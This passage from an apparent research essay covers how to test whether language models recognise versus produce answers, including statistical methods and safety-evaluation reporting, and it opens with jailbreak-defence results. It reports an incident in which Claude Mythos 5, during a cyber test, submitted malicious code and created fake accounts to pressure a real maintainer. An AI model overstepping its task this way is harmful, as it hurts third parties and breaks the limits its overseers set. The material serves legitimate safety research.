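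This formula does not make refusal depend on the harm signal, since each term can reach zero by itself. Training on the same examples couples refusal to the harm signal indirectly, by bringing the two directions closer together in the layers it targets.

Chua and colleagues tested the method with four kinds of prompt designed to defeat refusal.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After | Qwen2.5-7B, before | After |
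|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed, average of four kinds | 43.0% | 9.2% | 63.2% | 13.3% |
| Attacks that succeed, most resistant kind | 35.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 34.0% |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 10.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 2.6% |

General abilities hardly changed. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data also lowered the success rate of attacks on Llama, to 15.7%, but it more than doubled refusals of harmless requests. So the extra training on the two signals seems to help a model refuse more selectively.

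HARC can only strengthen a harm signal that is already present, and neither model showed much of one on the resistant attack's prompts. The signal from the answer also mattered less than the idea behind the method suggests. Versions that used only the prompt or only the answer reduced successful attacks about as much as the full version, and the main benefit of combining them was fewer unnecessary refusals. Chua and colleagues did not test the defence against attackers who know how it works, and they found that someone with access to the weights can undo it with a little more training.

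### An attack that the model called harmful

In all these experiments, the user asks for something harmful, but a model can also cause harm while doing a task that nobody would want it to refuse. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what models can do.

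Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

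Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. They let the model act and also asked it directly about the people it might target. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. While acting, it often reasoned that the people were part of the simulation, but the researchers judged its justifications for this invalid. They found similar results in models from other companies.

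The direct question works like a recognition test because it raises the possibility of harm and the model only has to confirm it. During the task, the model has to raise the issue itself and then act on its answer. Its frequent reasoning about simulated people suggests that in many runs it did raise the issue and then dismissed it. AISI found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Unless the model disbelieved what it was told, this counts against the explanation that it believed the people were simulated while acting and judged differently when asked.

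Training a model to refuse harmful requests would do little here, because retrieving the data was a legitimate assignment and the harm came from how the model did it. A signal that detects harm during the work itself might help more. Chua and colleagues tested such a signal only on answers to harmful requests, reading it from the first 32 tokens. Nobody has shown that it would work over a long task in which a harmful step comes hours after a harmless instruction. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how they would treat a real target.

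## How should an evaluation test for these gaps?

Researchers need to measure recognition and production on the same items, then modify the model and see whether the two scores change together. A test with only one format would not have revealed the mismatch between Mythos 5's actions and its answers about harm.

### Two scores for every item

Each item needs at least one question that supplies the answer and one that doesn't, in separate conversations so that the model can't copy the answer from one to the other. For facts, researchers should also ask for the name given the description and for the description given the name, because a model may have learned only one direction.

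With only two formats, it is hard to tell which of the differences between them matters. A longer series changes less at each step:

1. Ask the question with no candidates.
2. Add a hint, such as the first letter of the answer.
3. List the options, but have the model write out the answer.
4. Have the model choose an option by its letter.
5. Show one candidate at a time and ask whether it is right.
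6. Compare the probabilities of the candidates without asking about them.

For example, a model that does well at step 3 but badly at step 4 probably has trouble with the letters rather than the answers.

Guessing inflates some of these scores. If the raw accuracy is *a* and there are *k* options, the corrected accuracy is

$$a' = \frac{a - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

so 88% with four options becomes 84%. Researchers should also rotate the options. For yes/no questions, *d*′ separates knowledge from a habit of saying "yes". If *H* is the share of true statements that the model accepts and *F* the share of false ones,

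$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. A model that accepts 90% of true statements and 60% of false ones has a *d*′ of about 1.0. One that accepts only 60% of the true ones but 10% of the false ones has a *d*′ of about 1.5, so it is better at telling them apart.

The two tests should also be about equally hard for the unaltered model, with neither score close to 0 or 100%. The easiest way to make recognition harder is to use more plausible wrong options, such as wrong answers the model itself has given. This may make recognition too hard, because the options will then include an answer the model is known to prefer, so it makes sense to report results with ordinary options too.

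Researchers then need conditions that might push the scores in opposite directions, such as training checkpoints, pruning, steering, or fine-tuning on different kinds of answers. Comparing weak models with strong ones won't help much, because most scores rise together across models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. The scores could still depend on separate processes, since a developer who trains a bigger model on more data may improve many of them at once.

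### One model at five checkpoints

Suppose a developer tests a model on 400 items at five checkpoints, four from ordinary training and the fifth after some fine-tuning. The recognition test gives four answer options for each item, and the production test gives none. The table shows two possible results for the fifth checkpoint (all the numbers are invented).

| Checkpoint | Recognition | Production |
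|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 2 | 62% | 12% |
| 3 | 80% | 30% |
| 4 | 88% | 55% |
| 5, mild result | 84% | 41% |
| 5, reversed result | 76% | 66% |

A single strength that rises during training and slips back a little during fine-tuning is enough to explain the mild result. If the developer sorts the checkpoints by recognition, their production scores are also in order (5, 12, 30, 41, 55), so a line that never falls can pass through all five points on a plot of one score against the other. This is true even though the gap between the scores goes from 35 points to 50, falls to 33 and rises again to 43. Fine-tuning lowers production by 14 points and recognition by only 4, which looks like damage that mostly spares recognition, but a single strength can explain that difference too.

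The reversed result breaks this order. Both scores rise from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 4, but at checkpoint 5 recognition falls by 12 points while production rises by 11. A single strength cannot produce this pattern, called a reversed association, if neither score changes direction as that strength increases.

Psychologists call this kind of graph a state-trace plot. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, used it to re-examine reasoning experiments that other researchers had cited as evidence for separate intuitive and reflective kinds of thinking. The original analyses had mostly looked for factors that affected one score more than another, as in the mild result. That approach works only if scores rise in a straight line with the underlying strength, which is unlikely for a percentage that can't go above 100. Stephens and colleagues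 ran 16 tests of whether one variable could explain the data. Because many of the papers didn't report how much individual scores varied, Stephens and colleagues tried three plausible values for that variation. Six tests ruled out a single variable with the smallest value, and none did with the other two.

### Is the reversal more than noise?

A reversed association is fairly easy to test because it requires only four significant differences between pairs of conditions (Henson, 2011, *How to discover modules in mind and brain*). In the example, the developer has to show that recognition and production both rose from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 4, and that recognition fell while production rose from checkpoint 4 to checkpoint 5.

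McNemar's test suits these comparisons because the same items appear at both checkpoints. It ignores items whose result stayed the same. If *b* items went from wrong to right and *c* went from right to wrong, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose that from checkpoint 4 to 5 the model gained 84 items in production and lost 40. That is a net gain of 44 out of 400, or 11 points, and χ² is 44²/124, about 15.6. If it gained 18 items in recognition and lost 66, χ² is 48²/84, about 27.4. Both changes are far too large to be chance. With 100 items and a quarter as many changes in production (21 gained, 10 lost), an exact version of the test gives a *p*-value of about 0.07, so the developer could no longer be confident that production had risen.

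Comparing recognition with production at a single checkpoint is less useful. McNemar's test would almost always show a difference, but only because choosing among four options is easier than answering without them. The test also requires independent items, so twenty questions about one film shouldn't count as twenty items.

Five checkpoints make ten pairs, so, as with lesions, the developer should choose the pairs in advance or confirm any reversal on new items. The developer could also use the test that Stephens and colleagues used, which considers all the conditions at once. It finds the points closest to the data that rank the conditions in the same order on both scores, then uses simulated data to estimate how often a single variable would produce a misfit as large as the observed one. Results from the same items are usually correlated, and ignoring this can bias the test.

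A plot with no reversal doesn't establish that the model has only one process. Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, prove that a monotonic plot rules out a double dissociation but not a single one. They also show that a model with two systems can produce a single curve if only one quantity varies in the experiment.

They also object to treating every non-monotonic plot as evidence of two variables, because a single quantity may help a task up to a point and then hurt it. They suggest looking at the plot's shape instead. If one quantity is changing smoothly, the points should fall on a single curve, even if it bends back on itself, whereas two quantities that vary independently will spread the points over an area. Seeing the difference takes many points, which is a problem in experiments with people, but a developer can save a hundred checkpoints or try a hundred steering strengths.

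### Comparing one model with a few others

When there is no earlier checkpoint, a model can only be compared with other models. Neuropsychologists have the same problem when they compare one patient with a small group of healthy people. John Crawford, Paul Garthwaite and others developed methods for this that limit false alarms, as *The R package singcar* describes.

Crawford's basic test treats the controls as a sample and not as the whole population. For a case with score *x*\* and *n* controls with mean *x̄* and standard deviation *s*,

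$$t = \frac{x^* - \bar{x}}{s\sqrt{(n+1)/n}}$$

with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. Suppose ten comparable models average 50% on production with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the model under study scores 28%. It is 2.75 standard deviations below the mean, which would have a one-tailed probability of 0.003 if the mean and standard deviation were known exactly. The correct *t* is −2.62, with a probability of about 0.014.

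A low production score alone doesn't show a dissociation, since recognition might be equally low. Suppose the controls average 85% on recognition with a standard deviation of 4, and the model scores 87%, half a standard deviation above the mean. If its production score is 2.75 standard deviations below the mean, its two standardized scores differ by 3.25. How unusual this is depends on the correlation *r* between the two tests among the controls. If *r* is 0.7, differences between standardized scores have a standard deviation of √(2 − 2*r*), or 0.77, so the model's difference is about four standard deviations. Crawford and Garthwaite's Revised Standardized Difference Test makes this comparison and also corrects for estimating the means, standard deviations and correlation from a small sample. *Preserved Tool Knowledge in the Context of Impaired Action Knowledge*, a study of patient AA, used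 it to distinguish a "classical" dissociation, in which only one ability is impaired, from a "strong" one, in which both are impaired but one is much worse.

These tests assume that the controls' scores are normally distributed, a bad assumption when most models score close to 100%. In simulations with small samples, *Testing for a deficit in single-case studies* (2006) found that skewed scores with heavy tails could raise the false-alarm rate from the intended 5% to 10% for Crawford's test and 14% for simple standardized scores.

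The choice of controls matters more for models than for people. Ten fine-tuned versions of one base model will probably have similar scores, so almost any other model will look abnormal compared with them. But they are good controls for testing whether a particular fine-tuning run had an unusual effect.

### Two processes that have nothing to do with knowledge

Even a significant reversal may not be interesting because, as Henson notes, when one component passes its output to others, a reversed association shows only that there is more than one process somewhere in the chain. In a language model test, the chain includes reading the question, following the format and, for open answers, grading.

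The reversed result in the example could come entirely from the format and the grader. Suppose the model knows exactly as much at checkpoint 5 as at checkpoint 4, but fine-tuning has given it a habit of answering "A" on 19% of the multiple-choice questions. It still gets a quarter of those right, so its recognition score falls from 88% to 76%. Suppose also that another model grades the open answers. If it accepts a share *s* of correct answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, a true production score *p* appears as

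$$q = f + (s - f)\,p$$

If the grader accepts 95% of correct answers (*s*) and 5% of wrong ones (*f*), a true score of 55% appears as 54.5%. If the fine-tuned model writes more persuasively and the grader now accepts 30% of its wrong answers, the same true score appears as 66%.

A constant error can't reverse the order of the checkpoints, because *q* rises with *p* as long as *s* is greater than *f* and neither changes. Correcting for guessing doesn't change the order either. Researchers looking for a reversal should therefore worry most about errors that differ between conditions, and should check the grader against human judgments at each checkpoint. Constant errors still matter if they want to report the size of the gap.

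The answer format can cause a similar problem. Hu and Frank distinguish the difficulty of a problem from the extra demands of a test. Larger numbers make an arithmetic problem harder, whereas turning it into a story adds demands that have little to do with arithmetic. They tested ten checkpoints of OLMo 7B and found that its ability to continue digit patterns appeared earlier in forced choice than in production. So the gap can change during training just because a model gets better at handling the format.

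Guessing may account for some of the larger gap they found in small models, because they calculated the gap from raw accuracy. On their reasoning puzzles, for example, forced choice compared only two answers, so a model that knew nothing could score 50% by guessing and zero when it had to produce the answer. Guessing can't explain their word-prediction results, which showed the same trend without any options to choose from.

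Hu and Frank used only one wording for each question about language, although they note that Hu and Levy had found similar results with several. It is safer to choose a handful of wordings in advance, use them all at every checkpoint, and report the range of scores. If changing the wording moves the production score by ten points, a five-point change between checkpoints means little.

An evaluation should count refusals separately from correct and wrong answers. If a model answers 55% of questions correctly, gets 15% wrong and refuses 30%, its accuracy is 55% of all questions or 79% of those it attempted. The refused questions may be unusually hard, so neither figure measures its ability. If it answered every question, its accuracy would be between 55% and 85%. To narrow that range, researchers would have to disable refusal, as Orgad and colleagues did before measuring production of harmful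 content.

A model may also fail to produce an answer because the evaluation made too little effort to elicit it. Extra samples, worked examples, time to reason and light fine-tuning have all recovered answers that models did not give at first. If researchers use these methods for production but test recognition with a single question, the comparison instead unfairly favors production. An evaluation should report how many attempts and what kind of help each score involved.

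A few test items leaked into the training data would probably raise recognition scores before production scores, because models need less exposure to a fact to verify it than to produce it. Leaked multiple-choice questions could also teach a model which option is right without teaching it to answer open-ended questions. Hu and Frank don't consider such contamination a major concern when comparing formats, because they don't expect it to help one format more than another, but that seems too optimistic for recognition and production. An evaluation can avoid the problem by using invented facts or asking about events after the model's training data ends.

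### Tests made for people

Few existing evaluations take all these precautions. The pruning study used the same items in both formats but made only one kind of change, so it could show only a single dissociation. Lin and colleagues come closer, because they trained models on the same facts in two orders and found that production and recognition moved in opposite directions.

Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests from human psychology for a benchmark called NeuroCognition and gave them to ten models that can process images. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the model has to complete a pattern. In a spatial memory test, it has to search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes it has already ruled out. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, it has to infer a rule from feedback and detect when the rule changes.

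The text version of the matrices is useful here because it has the same 200 items in both formats, and a program checks the open answers against the stored rules, so scoring doesn't need a model grader.

| Model | Eight options | Open answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |

Grok did better than Claude in both formats, but it did better than GPT-5 only on multiple-choice questions and worse on open answers. This has the form of a reversed association, but the evidence is weak. GPT-5's lead on open answers is only 5 points, about one standard error with 200 items per model. The researchers had also turned off reasoning for Claude and Grok on this test but not for GPT-5. In a separate comparison of four models, turning off reasoning significantly improved multiple-choice scores and had mixed effects on open answers,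 so the apparent reversal may come from the reasoning settings. A better test would run each model with and without reasoning on the same items and compare the results item by item.

It's also unclear whether the tests measure the same abilities in models as in people. A person doing the box search has to remember which boxes are empty. The models could read the full history of their moves in the prompt, so Haznitrama and colleagues argue that their version isolates the ability to use that information. When they also gave people the history, the average score of 11 participants rose from 0.90 to 0.98 out of 1. Most of the difficulty for people was therefore in remembering, which the adapted test doesn't require.

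The models did much worse when they saw the boxes only as an image. Adding a text description raised GPT-5's score in one case from 0.63 to 0.99, which suggests that the trouble was in reading the image. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude instead that models struggle to manipulate information they already have, but GPT-5 manipulated the same information almost perfectly once it was in text.

The matrices have the opposite problem. People averaged 81% on the image version in earlier work but 43% to 44% on the text version, with nine participants in each format. Models did better on text. Haznitrama and colleagues regard both versions as tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, because that ability isn't supposed to depend on the medium. The scores suggest that the medium matters a lot, although the items differed.

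Evaluators can check whether a test predicts performance on other tests of the same ability. The image matrices correlated strongly (0.87) with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract visual reasoning, but across only six models. The other two tests had weaker correlations with their chosen counterparts (0.43 and 0.24), and neither was statistically significant. Evaluators can also check whether the same conditions are hard for people and models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro resembled people in this respect about as much as people resembled each other, but the other eight models did not. The same test may therefore measure something close to the human ability in one model and something else in another, and this may also be true of the word-choice items in the Text Aphasia Battery.

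### Does the method assume separate faculties?

Looking for dissociations assumes a mind made of parts, each with its own job, and a language model may not be like that. Ashby and Bamber give a reason to take this objection seriously. They imagine firing a cannonball and recording its maximum height, time in the air and distance travelled, while varying the gunpowder, the weight of the ball and the angle of the barrel. Two parameters explain all the results. One observer might call the flight a single process, governed by Newton's laws. Another might count two processes, one that sets the ball's speed and one that sets its direction. A third might also count two, the ball's horizontal motion and its vertical motion. The data can't show which observer is right, because all three agree about the physics and disagree only about what counts as a process.

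Henson accepts that finding two processes is only a start. Someone once asked whether different patterns of brain activity for pictures of Chinese and Japanese food would show that the brain has a module for each cuisine. Henson answered that researchers would then test other explanations, such as differences in the food's shape or colour. A developer who finds a reversed association between recognition and production should likewise test whether grading, answer format or training direction explains it before proposing separate mechanisms.

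The case for using dissociations in evaluations is stronger if the aim is to predict one ability from a measurement of the other, including after pruning or fine-tuning. If recognition hardly changes while production falls, as in the pruning study, a multiple-choice test is a poor way to check the pruned model. A reversal is a bigger problem, because then no single formula will convert one score into the other in every condition. Both conclusions hold whether or not the model has separate faculties for recognition and production.

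### What a safety evaluation should report

A safety evaluation should report both scores and state which of them its claim relies on, because the other score can be misleading.

| Safety claim | What it relies on | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't write usable instructions for a weapon | Production, with refusal disabled and strong elicitation | A low score from a model that was refusing |
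| A copy of the model will catch its mistakes | Recognition of errors the model really makes, with the false-alarm rate | Success at rejecting errors that researchers made up |
| The model will report a problem without being asked | Production of the report | Correct answers when someone asks about the problem directly |
| The model will avoid causing harm during a task | Its actions during the task | A correct verdict when someone describes the harm |

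An evaluation should also report how the two results combine on each item, because averages can hide this. Suppose two models each recognize 80 of 100 answers and produce 50. The first recognizes every answer it produces, so it recognizes 30 that it doesn't produce and fails both tests on 20. The second recognizes and produces 35, only recognizes 45, and only produces 15. A single memory strength per item could easily explain the first model's results. The 15 answers that the second model produces but doesn't recognize need another explanation, such as bad answer options, a lenient grader or facts learned in only one direction.

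Before claiming that a model lacks a dangerous ability, evaluators should focus most on the items where it recognizes the correct answer but doesn't produce it. More samples, a hint or some fine-tuning are most likely to elicit the answer on these items, so evaluators should try those methods before concluding that the model can't produce it.
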